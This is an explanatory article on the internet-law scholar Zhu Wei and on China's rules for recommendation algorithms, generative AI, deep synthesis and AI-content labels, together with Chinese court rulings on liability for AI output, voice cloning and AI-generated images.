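# Zhu Wei's public commentary on internet and AI regulation in China

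## Who Zhu Wei is and which rules he comments on

Zhu Wei (朱巍) is a scholar of internet law at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. He writes for the Chinese press about new rules for online platforms and AI. Most of those rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Between December 2021 and March 2025, the CAC and other ministries issued four sets of these rules, covering recommendation algorithms, generative AI, labels for AI-generated content, and "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including face-swapping.

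### His post and his writing for the press

The best evidence of Zhu's position is his byline on a column that the regional news site Zhejiang Online ran on 25 June 2016, which lists him as deputy director of the university's Communication Law Research Center (传播法研究中心). Whether he still holds that post is unconfirmed, as are his training, his main books and papers, and whether he runs an account on the messaging app WeChat. It is also unclear whether he has advised regulators, courts or companies. This matters most for a reader weighing his opinions, because a scholar who helped draft a rule, or who helps a platform comply with it, has a stake in how the public understands it.

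The 2016 column is a good example of how he works. The CAC released thirteen articles of rules for search engines at nine in the morning, and Zhejiang Online carried Zhu's commentary the same day. The rules followed a scandal that spring over the death of Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer who had paid for a treatment he found through the search engine Baidu. A CAC-led team had investigated the company and published its demands on 9 May.

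Zhu explained the new rules article by article for lay readers. He said search companies that sell placement in their results would have to check their customers' credentials, limit the share of paid results on a page, set paid results visibly apart from ordinary ones and mark each of them. A company that discovered plainly illegal material in its results would have to stop showing it, keep a record and report it. He also told users that if a search company harmed them, they could seek an apology, the disabling of a link, or money, including damages for emotional harm.

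He praised the rules warmly, calling them a milestone, scientific and comprehensive. He tied the article on paid search to a speech by Xi Jinping and found no fault with any of the provisions. Some of the praise was too generous. He wrote that the rules were the first in the world to bring paid search into communication law, which is true only on a narrow reading, because the US Federal Trade Commission had been pressing search engines to mark paid results since 2002, although it did so by letter. He also thought the rules marked a shift from outside control towards self-regulation by the industry, but the four later sets of rules show that the next decade went largely the other way. None of this is evidence that he was speaking for the regulator, but it suggests reading his same-day commentary mainly as explanation and only secondarily as criticism.

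A second column, written on a different kind of occasion, appeared on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the newspaper *Global Times*, after journalists had exposed a trade in "laundered" articles (other people's work reworked to pass as new). The author's name has the same two characters and the subject fits, so this is very probably the same Zhu Wei. The column has no firm date, but it refers to the newly revised Copyright Law, so it was written after the legislature adopted that law in November 2020.

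In *“洗稿”本质是侵害著作权* ("Article laundering is in essence copyright infringement"), Zhu distinguished several methods of laundering. With AI, a launderer can combine passages from dozens of articles into one, which makes it hard to establish whether the result infringes copyright, and whose. A cruder method is to lift part of one article and change the headline, which anyone can spot. He also counted it as laundering to publish a fragment of an article, recording or speech alone, since the fragment may no longer mean what its author meant, and he thought this practice was doing great harm to public opinion. He was applying existing law to a news story rather than explaining a new rule, and he drew on copyright law to discuss authors' rights and on the CAC's content rules to discuss sensational headlines.

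### Press comment and official interpretation

Columns like these can persuade, but they have no legal force. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress officially interprets statutes, the Supreme People's Court interprets the law for use in trials, and ministries interpret their own rules. A ministry's interpretation is as binding as the rule itself. Since 2018 the Supreme People's Court has let judges draw on prevailing academic opinion when they explain a decision, but they must still base the decision itself on law.

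Two passages in the 2016 column show the difference between the text of the search rules and Zhu's own views. The rules obliged a company to act when it "discovered" illegal results. Zhu read that word broadly, to include discovery through the company's own monitoring by staff and software, complaints from the public, and notices from people whose rights were at stake. His reading is sensible and would make it hard for a company to plead ignorance, but a search company could have argued for a narrower one. He also wrote that the investigators' demands on Baidu applied to every search company. These included an end to ranking results by payment alone and a scheme under which the platform compensates users first. However, nothing in the thirteen articles extended those demands to Baidu's competitors.

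Zhu pointed out that the search rules could not settle whether paid search results counted as advertising, because a ministry-level rule cannot interpret a statute such as the Advertising Law. The question was still open and had financial consequences, since advertising law would have brought heavier duties. He said that the industry was waiting for a separate set of rules on internet advertising. Those rules came in July 2016 and did treat paid search promotion of goods and services as advertising. They were also only a ministry-level rule, so by Zhu's argument they could not formally interpret the statute either. This mattered little in practice, because the agency that issued them also enforced the Advertising Law.

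Some texts fall between a column and an official interpretation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes commentary on its own rules, such as an essay on the legal principles behind the algorithm rules, titled *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* in English. Such an essay is good evidence of how the regulator wants people to read a rule, and a careful company will follow it, but it is not a formal interpretation. The Supreme People's Court also issues guidance to judges. According to 人民网's *“说法”特别策划* (2026), a feature on the *People's Daily* news site, the court's opinion of 7 September 2026 on AI disputes was the first document from China's highest court to set out rules for deciding AI cases.

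### The four sets of rules

All four rank below statutes. The first three are ministry rules, and the CAC issued the fourth by notice, which ranks lower still. A regulator can enforce them against companies, but in a civil suit between private parties, a judge bases the decision on statutes and uses texts like these only in support.

**Algorithm Provisions (in force since 1 March 2022).** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued these on 31 December 2021 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. Toner, Creemers and Webster noted in *Translation* (2022), written for DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, that the CAC had been the only administering authority in the draft. The Provisions bind anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. This group is wider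 than the name suggests, because the official text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), counts content generation, ranking, search and the dispatch systems that assign orders to delivery riders as algorithmic recommendation, alongside personalised feeds.

The duty that users noticed first concerns the off switch. Companies must offer either a version of the service that does not rely on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The word "either" gives them some room, because a company can comply with a feed that is the same for everyone. A Chinese commentary from the time, translated as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, called this a world first and went on to discuss how hard it might be to put into practice. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

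The other main duty is registration, which Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of the Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations* classes as a business registration requirement. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file their details with the CAC within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm, its purpose and the company's own assessment of its safety. Because companies file after launch, registration is a record for the regulator and not a licence to operate.

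**Deep Synthesis Provisions (in force since 10 January 2023).** The CAC issued these in November 2022 with the ministries for industry and for public security. They bind companies that offer deep synthesis services, firms that supply the underlying technology, and users. The technique has ordinary uses in film, sound production and the media. Shuai (2023) wrote in the *China Daily* article *Deep synthesis must be kept in check to prevent its misuse* that its most controversial use is the deepfake, which replaces one person's face or voice with another's.

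That is where these rules overlap with personality rights, the rights that civil law gives every person in their name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy. People can sue to stop infringements of these rights and to recover damages. The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, has a separate book on personality rights and forbids anyone to infringe a person's likeness by forging it with information technology. The code also limits these rights, for instance by balancing them against news reporting. Wei (2021), in *不同权利平衡的总结和创新*, credited the code with the first systematic treatment of that balance, which courts had worked out case by case for decades.

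The Deep Synthesis Provisions add a consent step for services that let users edit faces or voices. The company must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but this clause does not require the company to check that the person consented. Companies must also put a conspicuous mark on output that could confuse or mislead the public. The listed cases include face swaps, imitated voices and chatbots that simulate a person. Companies must embed a technical mark in everything their service produces, and nobody may remove or hide the marks.

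**Interim Measures (in force since 15 August 2023).** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. After an unusually visible revision, it issued the final text on 13 July with six other bodies, including the economic planning commission and the ministries for education and science. The Measures bind "providers", companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. The final text (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) excludes companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) traced this exclusion to comments on the draft in *平衡与发展*, a law-firm note from July 2023. They thought it took a large compliance burden off model development and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI only in-house.

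Providers must train their models on lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information they use. They are also responsible for the content their models generate. Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids output that incites subversion of the state or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or consists of pornography or harmful falsehoods. It also requires providers to guard against discrimination when they choose training data and design their algorithms. A provider that finds illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model, and report the matter.

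The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no language model of the time could meet. The final version requires providers to take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. A provider can show that it took such measures even when a particular answer is wrong.

**Labeling Measures (in force since 1 September 2025).** The CAC issued these in March 2025 with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator. They build on the labels introduced by the Deep Synthesis Provisions and also bind platforms, the companies that host or distribute what users post. An explicit label is easy to see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in an audio clip. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it, and records that the content is AI-generated, which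 provider made it and a reference number for the item.

Providers attach the labels, and platforms check uploaded files for them. Users must declare any AI-generated material they post. When a platform finds an implicit label in a file's data, it must tell the public that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

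In one sizeable exception, a provider may supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for this, the user agreement states the user's own duty to label, and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Whether the content is visibly labeled then depends on the user.

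## His views on the rules for algorithms, generative AI, face-swapping and labels

Zhu is not known to have discussed any of the four sets of rules in an article or interview, either in Chinese or in the English-language outlets that often quote Chinese legal scholars. He may still have commented on them, since he wrote quickly about the search rules in 2016. His two known columns touch on some of the same problems, and the disputes over the newer rules are well documented.

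### Recommendation algorithms

Zhu's 2016 column comes closest to the subject of the Algorithm Provisions, which count search ranking as a form of recommendation. He was concerned then with money, and wanted search companies to limit paid results and set them apart. The Algorithm Provisions deal more with what a company knows about its customers. Besides requiring an off switch and registration, they forbid companies to use a customer's preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lists this ban among the main duties. Because the ban covers only "unreasonable" differences, it would probably allow a discount for new customers, but it would probably forbid charging someone more because their history suggests that they never compare prices.

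A breach is hard to prove because a customer sees only one price and knows nothing about the model behind it. The Beijing Internet Court has faced a similar imbalance in disputes between platforms and merchants. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (费, 2026), a report for China National Radio, described an e-commerce platform that used its own model to rank the quality of goods and deducted money from merchants based on the ranking. The platform could not explain how the model's logic led to the penalties. Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, said that a platform that writes the rules and imposes the penalties holds all the relevant information, so it should have to prove that a penalty is lawful and reasonable. That reasoning concerns penalties under a contract, so a shopper who sued over personalised prices might not get the same treatment.

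### The softening of the generative AI rules

The date of any comment on generative AI matters because a scholar writing between April and July 2023 was discussing a stricter text than the one now in force. Comments may have been able to influence the text for only part of that period. According to the official text of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, the CAC approved the Interim Measures at a meeting on 23 May, six weeks after it published the draft, but the public did not see the approved version until 13 July.

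The first big change was in scope. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China, but this left developers unsure whether the rules covered models they were still building. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (Han Kun, 2023), a law firm's marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that the CAC deleted the reference to development. The final version also exempts work not offered to the public, and any special state rules on news publishing, film-making and artistic creation take precedence over it.

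The second change concerned penalties. Under the draft, where no existing law set a punishment, the authorities could fine a provider that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one, and could order it to end the service permanently. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, noted that the final Article 21 drops both the fines and the power to terminate a service. Regulators now first tell the company to correct the violation, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious. PwC read this as a sign that lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation.

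Dropping the power to terminate a service was probably a bigger concession than dropping the fines. The draft capped the fines at 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large technology company, and regulators can still impose the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A suspension, unlike a termination, can end once the company has fixed the problem, so an investor can treat it as a delay.

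Lawyers and scholars broadly agree that the revision relaxed the draft rules. Duan, Cai and Jin thought the final text showed more tolerance for an immature technology. 川島 (2025) went further in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a discussion paper from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, calling the revision a sharp turn from a draft dominated by control to rules that took more account of innovation. But political controls were not relaxed. Providers remained responsible for what their models generate, and the ban on subversive and separatist content stayed.

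### Face-swapping and cloned voices

The best-documented impersonations from 2025 used cloned voices as well as faces. In August, the Fujian newspaper report *奥运冠军带货土鸡蛋？AI克隆声音侵权！* (海峡都市报, 2025) described an account whose 17 videos all imitated the voice of the Olympic diver Quan Hongchan to sell eggs. The voice asked fans to help her support her mother. One video had 11,000 likes, and many commenters thought they were hearing Quan. The linked product page showed 47,000 sales, though some buyers may not have come from the videos. Quan's family had already told reporters in April that she had not endorsed any such produce.

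The same report covered accounts that used AI-generated videos of well-known Chinese investors to draw people into livestreams about shares. Many of the fakes were crude. In one stream the supposed investor never appeared, and a man's voice played on a loop until the broadcast ended after a few minutes. A lawyer told the paper that crude fakes could help a swindler, because wary viewers leave early and those who stay are easier to deceive. If so, labels may be least useful to the viewers who are easiest to deceive, since someone who misses a badly spliced head may also miss a line of small text.

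The press presented the Labeling Measures, due to take effect that September, as an answer to this trade. However, the Deep Synthesis Provisions had required a conspicuous mark on imitated voices since January 2023, so a company whose service produced the egg videos without one was already breaking the rules. This duty falls on the company offering the service, which leaves a gap. Pan Jiming, a security specialist quoted by 海峡都市报, said anyone can clone a voice from one clear sample with an open-source model. A seller who runs such a model on a home computer has no provider to add the mark. Pan wanted restrictions at the source, including limits on how long people could use the code and for what. A developer would probably struggle to enforce such limits once others have downloaded the model.

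That leaves much of the work to platforms. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Actress Wen Zhengrong in Livestream Scams* (2025), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, records that sellers used the actress's likeness in livestreams to promote products without her consent. These reports appeared in November 2025, after the Labeling Measures had taken effect. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, responded with a crackdown. KrASIA's *Douyin cracks down on AI imposters* (2025) reports its vice-president Li Liang as saying that it had penalised more than 11,000 accounts since October and removed thousands of infringing items. The company's figures measure its enforcement, so they cannot show whether impersonation was rising or falling, but they suggest that the new labels had not deterred many impersonators in the first two months.

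环球网's *AI乱象治理 要“打假”也要能“辨真”*, the text of a 2025 state television interview, discusses a video that imitated the voice of the news presenter Bai Yansong to spread an uplifting message, not to sell anything. Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought even this did harm. It infringed Bai's rights, and it gave the message unearned authority because people expect what they hear in a newsreader's voice to be true. A clear label would remove much of that authority, but the video would still infringe Bai's rights.

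### Labels and mistaken accusations

In 2016 Zhu supported marking every paid search result, so he might welcome AI labels too. But AI labels are harder to apply, because a platform often has to guess whether AI produced a post, while a search company knows which advertisers have paid it. Labels also would not solve the problem he raised in his column on laundered articles, because an implicit label can identify the provider whose model combined dozens of articles but does not list the articles.

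The rules have two further weaknesses. First, their duties overlap, since a face-swapped video can need both a conspicuous mark under the Deep Synthesis Provisions and an explicit label under the Labeling Measures. Second, the Labeling Measures provide no appeal for a person whose own writing a platform marks as suspected AI output. They require regulators to punish violations under other laws, which is little help to a user whose work the platform has wrongly marked.

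One such accusation led to a case in the Beijing Internet Court. A user surnamed Tang posted an answer on a platform that required people to declare AI-generated material. The platform decided that the answer contained undeclared AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied having used AI, appealed to the platform without success and then sued for breach of contract. The platform told the court that software had flagged the answer and human reviewers had confirmed the result. It refused to explain how the detection worked, saying this would expose technical secrets.

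Tang won the case. According to the court's summary (北京互联网法院, *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务*, 2026), the platform was entitled to check for AI content but needed a reasonable basis for its conclusion. Tang had written the answer on the spot, so it was unrealistic to demand drafts or source files. Because the platform controlled the detection process and its results, it had to produce evidence or a reasonable explanation. It produced neither, so the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

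The summary reports no finding that Tang wrote the text without AI. The platform lost because it could not justify its decision. This precedent is more useful to other users than a finding about one answer would have been, since very few people can prove that they did not use a chatbot. The ruling still leaves platforms considerable discretion. The Beijing Internet Court asks for a "moderate" explanation, in terms that users can understand, of how the algorithm works and what they can do about a mistake. A platform might respond with a general description of its detector that says little about the post in question. The court's point about drafts also depended on the kind of text involved, so a novelist might have to produce drafts.

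The Labeling Measures call only for a "suspected AI" notice on a post like the one in Tang's case, so the platform was applying its own rules when it penalized the author by hiding the answer and silencing them. This matters in deciding who should check labels, because a mistaken notice is irritating, but the same mistake does much more harm when a platform treats it as grounds for punishment.

费 reported that the court accepted 311 disputes over platform penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of these probably did not involve AI labels, because the total also covers livestreaming bans, frozen payments and penalties for merchants. But more users and merchants are now willing to challenge a platform's decision in court, and automated detection gives them another reason to do so.

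### Whether the rules are lenient by design

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's AI regulation is strategically lenient. On her account, the state uses the rules to signal that it wants the industry to grow, and they may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American competitors. She warns that this leniency could also leave regulation lagging behind the technology and eventually lead to accidents or even disasters.

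The 2023 revision is strong evidence for her view. Within three months the CAC had exempted work that does not reach the public, dropped its specific fines and relaxed the accuracy requirement. The Labeling Measures, which came out a year after her article, fit her view less well because they gave providers and platforms new duties, and the ban on politically sensitive output does not fit it at all. The rules seem lenient towards companies that develop models but much less lenient about what those models may generate for the public.

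Her worry about lag also applies to impersonation, but there the delay was in enforcing an existing rule. The rule requiring labels on cloned voices was already more than two and a half years old when Quan Hongchan's imitators were selling eggs.

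## His views on who is liable for AI harm, and how Chinese courts have ruled

Zhu has said in the press that video platforms should review what their users post. He is not known to have said who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or to have commented on the 2026 Court Opinion. His argument about platforms is still relevant because Chinese courts have had to decide how far platform rules apply to AI companies.

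### The notice rule

Articles 1194 to 1197 of the Civil Code cover harm that people do through online services. A user who infringes someone's rights is liable. Whether the platform is also liable depends largely on what it knew, and under the notice rule, the injured person can make sure it knows by notifying it.

Suppose a photographer finds her picture in a stranger's post. She sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence of the infringement and her real identity. The platform must promptly forward the notice to the user and take measures that suit the evidence and the type of service, such as removing the post. If it fails to act in time, it becomes jointly liable with the user for the additional harm, and she can collect that part from either of them. The user may reply with a declaration, also backed by evidence, that there was no infringement. The platform forwards the declaration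 to her and tells her she can complain to the authorities or sue. If she does neither within a reasonable time, the platform must lift the measures. If her notice was mistaken, she must pay for any damage it caused.

Chinese lawyers call this arrangement a "safe harbour" and its main exception the "red flag" rule. Under Article 1197, a platform that knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, even if nobody sent a notice. Liability therefore often depends on how readily a court decides that the platform should have known.

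### Zhu's case for stricter review by platforms

Zhu wanted short-video apps to do much more than wait for notices. *Clearer copyright rules urged*, a *China Daily* report (Cao, 2019), quoted him on plagiarism. Zhu, then an associate law professor, called strict review of the apps' content "urgent and necessary". Short-video apps had 648 million users in China by the end of 2018, and a government campaign launched that September had removed 570,000 copied videos.

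Zhu argued that the apps could tell one kind of content from another because they sorted users' uploads and chose when to show them to people likely to enjoy them. Older platforms had often complained that reviewing uploads was too difficult, but he thought the sorting technology had made that excuse invalid. He added that some popular apps already used AI to help find obvious copies.

This is a good answer to a company that claims to know nothing about its own content, but it proves less about copyright than Zhu wanted. Software can recognise a comedy sketch and pick out the people who would enjoy it without checking whether the uploader has a licence. To catch copies, a platform needs a separate system that compares uploads with a library of protected works. Liu Xiaohai, an intellectual property professor at Tongji University who agreed with Zhu, told Cao that legislators could require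 such filtering and that the platforms' earnings should cover the cost.

A Beijing court later took a position closer to Zhu's without any new statute. The streaming company iQIYI sued ByteDance, the owner of the news app Toutiao, after the app recommended clips that users had taken from the television series *Story of Yanxi Palace*. In the Chinese account of the case that CSIS translated, iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew or should have known that the clips were infringing. The court found ByteDance liable for assisting the infringement and awarded iQIYI two million yuan. It reasoned that a company that gains from recommending content owes a higher duty of care than one that only stores it.

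Zhu's view of platforms applies only partly to AI services. A provider trains its model and can filter the answers, so it has more control over the output than a video app has over its users' uploads. By his logic, it should carry a heavier duty. But a video app can inspect a finished clip before publishing it, while a chatbot generates a new answer for each prompt, and there may be no original to compare it with. Zhu acknowledged a similar difficulty in his column on laundered articles. He might favour strict duties for AI providers, but it is hard to see how they could review answers the way he wanted video apps to review clips.

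### Host or producer

The notice rule assumes that a user made the content and the company only carried it. But when a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the false statement comes from the provider's model, and the user may have asked an innocent question. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives providers the responsibilities of a content producer, but a ministry rule cannot by itself decide a claim for damages.

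Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, thinks the regulators created this difficulty by failing to separate supplying content from supplying a service. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on copyright liability, he accepts that a generative model differs from a storage or search service in where its content comes from, how it produces that content and how people use it. He still classes AI platforms as network service providers and would apply the notice rule to them by analogy. He points out that courts have long handled new kinds of online service this way.

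Under his version, a provider would have to do more than remove a file. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. After a valid notice, the provider should also mark the parts of an output that involve someone else's work.

Wang Yanjie, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, puts more weight on the provider's part in making the content. At a July 2026 conference, covered by the business news site 每经网 in *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”*, Wang argued that people and machines now create content together, and that this has broken down the old division between supplying content and supplying technology. Wang said courts should consider the provider's roles as both producer and platform in the circumstances of each case.

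The Beijing Internet Court had already used similar reasoning in a case about an app that let users build AI companions. Users had made companions with the name and likeness of a public figure surnamed He. The company argued that the users had supplied the material. The court held that the app's design had organised and encouraged what the users did, so the company was supplying content and could not claim to be a neutral technology provider. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright*, the Supreme People's Court endorsed the principle that a person's rights extend to their virtual image, and that nobody may create or use that image without permission.

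Wang's account fits the case of the invented criminal record better than Xiong's does, because no user there was at fault who could share liability with the provider. Xiong's works better in copyright, where users often ask for a protected character by name. It also gives companies clearer instructions, since Wang's assigns the provider two roles without specifying what it must do.

### The 2026 Court Opinion

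The Supreme People's Court's position is closer to Xiong's. Article 3 of its Opinion makes fault the test for liability for AI harm unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Under Article 7, judges should be cautious about holding generative AI providers liable. When a model automatically generates content that infringes personality rights, the provider becomes liable if the injured person notifies it and it does not promptly take measures such as stopping the infringing output. If a user maliciously steered the model into producing the content, the user is liable, and so is the provider if it ignores a notice.

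Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained the reasoning at the press conference, which state television reported in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). He said the output depends on training data, parameters and the user's prompt, and a provider can hardly foresee every prompt. There is also too much output for the provider to predict, review and intercept each infringing item in advance. But once someone points out the problem, the provider can and should act.

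This limits the damages a provider owes but doesn't change what the regulator requires. Providers must still prevent banned content under the Interim Measures, so the CAC could order a company to correct its model because of an output even if a court would award no damages for it.

Jiang Peishan's account of the drafting in the *People's Court Daily*, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), shows that the judges did not want the safe harbour to protect everyone. The drafters thought generative AI resembled earlier online services closely enough to justify the analogy. Members of the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, worried about companies that profit while ignoring obvious infringements. They said courts could still apply Article 1197 in such cases. The Opinion has no separate article on this, and the drafters addressed it in a published commentary, so a lawyer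 who read only the Opinion might overestimate how well providers are protected.

In the best-known statement of principle, Li Jian, the head of the court's intellectual property division, said that nobody escapes responsibility merely because AI generated the content, and that liability should match a party's control and duty of care. Li was speaking about copyright, but Cheng Zijiao, a commentator at the *Beijing News*, treated the remark in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) as the principle behind the whole document. Cheng welcomed it as a rejection of two extremes, never holding the platform liable and always holding it liable.

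Zhu also based his 2019 argument on control, but he concluded that video apps should review their content strictly, while the Supreme People's Court has concluded that AI providers may usually wait for a notice before acting. Much of the difference is probably due to the technology, since a video app can check a finished file.

Notices also work less well against a model than against a post. A platform can delete a post and the injured person can see that it is gone, but a model may repeat the same falsehood in other words to a user the victim will never meet. Under the Opinion, if a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or data it holds, the court may accept what the other side says they would show. That will help claimants who already know about an output, but not people who never hear of it.

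### The AI cases

Zhu is not known to have discussed any of the court cases below, including the two most useful reference points, the "Spring Breeze" image case and the Guangzhou false-answer case.

**Images.** In February 2023, a man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. He chose the model, wrote prompts for what to include and exclude, and adjusted the settings. After he posted the picture online, a writer surnamed Liu cropped out his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court over the use of his picture and the loss of his credit (*Li v. Liu*, 2023).

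Li won. According to the court's 2025 collection of AI cases, the judges watched a demonstration in which changing a few prompts or settings produced a different picture. They concluded that Li's choices reflected his taste and judgment, so the picture was an original work of art. Under Chinese copyright law, only people and organisations can be authors, so the model could not be the author. SpicyIP's *AI and Copyright* (2023) reports that Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

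Xiong Qi also thinks courts should apply the ordinary tests of originality and human intellectual effort to AI images. SCL's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) describes a similar 2025 ruling by a court in Changshu, about a picture of half a heart that its maker had generated with Midjourney and refined in Photoshop. Neither ruling settles the law nationally. The Supreme People's Court deliberately left the question out of its Opinion because judges had too little experience and could not agree. It did the same with the use of copyrighted works for training.

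Being the author of an AI-generated picture, as the user was in *Li v. Liu*, does not necessarily make the user liable for any infringement in it. In its first case on infringing output from a large model, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable after its image service let users generate pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that the court found the company had not taken reasonable care, and cited breaches of both the Interim Measures and the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan and adopt technical measures to prevent more such pictures. The regulator's rules helped define the care a provider owed in a private dispute.

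A voice actor surnamed Yin made recordings for a company that owned the copyright in them. The company gave the recordings to a software firm, which used them to build a synthetic voice, and Yin sued five companies. On 23 April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court held that Yin's rights covered the synthetic voice because people could recognise it as Yin's (WIPO, 2025). According to Marks & Clerk's *China's first AI voice personality rights infringement rulings and implications*, copyright in a recording does not include permission to clone the speaker's voice. The court ordered the copyright owner and the software firm to pay 250,000 yuan in damages. The other companies owed nothing because they were not at fault.

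The Supreme People's Court named this a "typical case" in May 2025. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) loosely compares the designation to an American court marking a decision as precedent.

A claim can also fail if the public would not recognise the voice. In another case, a man said that an app's "Meng Shuai" voice was his, and produced reports showing a similarity of 88 to 95 per cent. The company produced reports showing about 65 per cent, and argued that ordinary users would not connect the voice with him because he was not well known. Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice* reports that the court listened to the samples and found no infringement. This reasoning favours celebrities, because a clone of an unknown person's voice may deceive that person's mother even though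 the public would not recognise it.

In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided two cases about an app that turned other people's videos into face-swapping templates. Because customers replaced the performers' faces with their own, the court based liability on the use of the performers' personal information rather than their likenesses. The app's owner was liable even though it had hired another company to do the face-swapping (Taylor Wessing, 2024).

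Years after the celebrated tea scholar Zhang Tianfu died in 2017 aged 108, a tea company released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Zhang spoke about a long life of tasting tea. *Legal Daily* covered the controversy in *“数字复活”茶学界泰斗引发争议*, along with complaints by the families of two dead entertainers whom strangers had "revived". Experts told the newspaper that people should be able to give or refuse permission for this in advance, and that regulators should pay more attention to the technology and the main platforms.

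The Opinion lets close relatives sue over the unauthorised use of a dead person's digital image when it infringes the person's name, likeness or reputation. The drafters added this at the adjudication committee's request. The rule suits a case like Zhang's but is less helpful when a relative wants the digital revival, as when the musician Bao Xiaobai recreated his dead daughter so that he could talk with her. It does little to help if other members of such a family object.

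**False answers.** Someone asked an AI service whether an institution was "legitimate" (正规). The service answered no, and the institution sued. Hu Jianmin of the Guangzhou Internet Court described the case at the July conference. The judges noted that the question allowed only a yes or a no, that "legitimate" had no clear meaning, and that the wording had helped steer the answer. They concluded that the provider could not bear all the responsibility. To assess how much care the provider had taken, they considered whether its data sources were trustworthy, whether its technology met current standards and whether anyone had intervened in the output.

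The reasoning is persuasive about the provider's fault but harsh towards the user. It is sensible to ask whether an institution is legitimate before paying it. It is also unclear how the point about wording helps the institution, which did not write the question and is unlikely to want to sue a prospective customer for asking it. Jiang mentions two other cases of this kind, one in which the provider was not liable and another in which a provider was liable after its model invented criminal charges.

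### A fake advertisement

Suppose a cosmetics seller uses an online face-swapping tool to put a famous actor's face on a hired model in a video clip, then posts the clip as an advertisement on a video platform. The actor loses 100,000 yuan before she notifies the platform, and another 40,000 because the platform leaves the advertisement up. Zhu has no documented view on the liability of the seller or the toolmaker in such a case, so their liability has to be worked out from the Opinion.

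The seller is liable for the full 140,000 yuan, because the Opinion treats the unauthorised use of a recognisable digital likeness as an infringement. If the advertisement amounts to fraud, the seller's customers can also claim punitive damages. Under consumer law these are three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, so someone who paid 100 yuan for a jar of cream could claim 500 yuan on top of a refund. If the actor can show that delay would do her irreparable harm, she can ask the court to order an immediate stop before it rules on damages.

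The toolmaker probably owes nothing for this first advertisement if the seller supplied the actor's photograph and nobody had complained. After a notice, it has to block the relevant instructions or stop generating her face, and if it lets the seller make a second advertisement, it shares liability for that one. If it offered the actor's face as a ready-made template, it would be using her likeness itself and could not argue that it was waiting for a notice. Failing to prompt the seller to get her consent, as the Deep Synthesis Provisions require, would also count against it if a court reasoned as the Guangzhou judges did about Ultraman. The Opinion's open-source provision might shield a developer from liability if it only published part of the code for free and openly described its functions and risks.

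The platform hosts a finished video, so the ordinary notice rule applies and it is jointly liable with the seller for the 40,000 yuan. If the actor proves that the platform should have recognised the fake from the start, it is jointly liable for the full 140,000. Each earlier fake of the same person strengthens that argument. For example, Douyin had removed more than 10,000 fake videos of Wen Zhengrong by November 2025, according to China Daily (2025), although its vice-president denied that the fake livestreams in that affair had taken place on Douyin.

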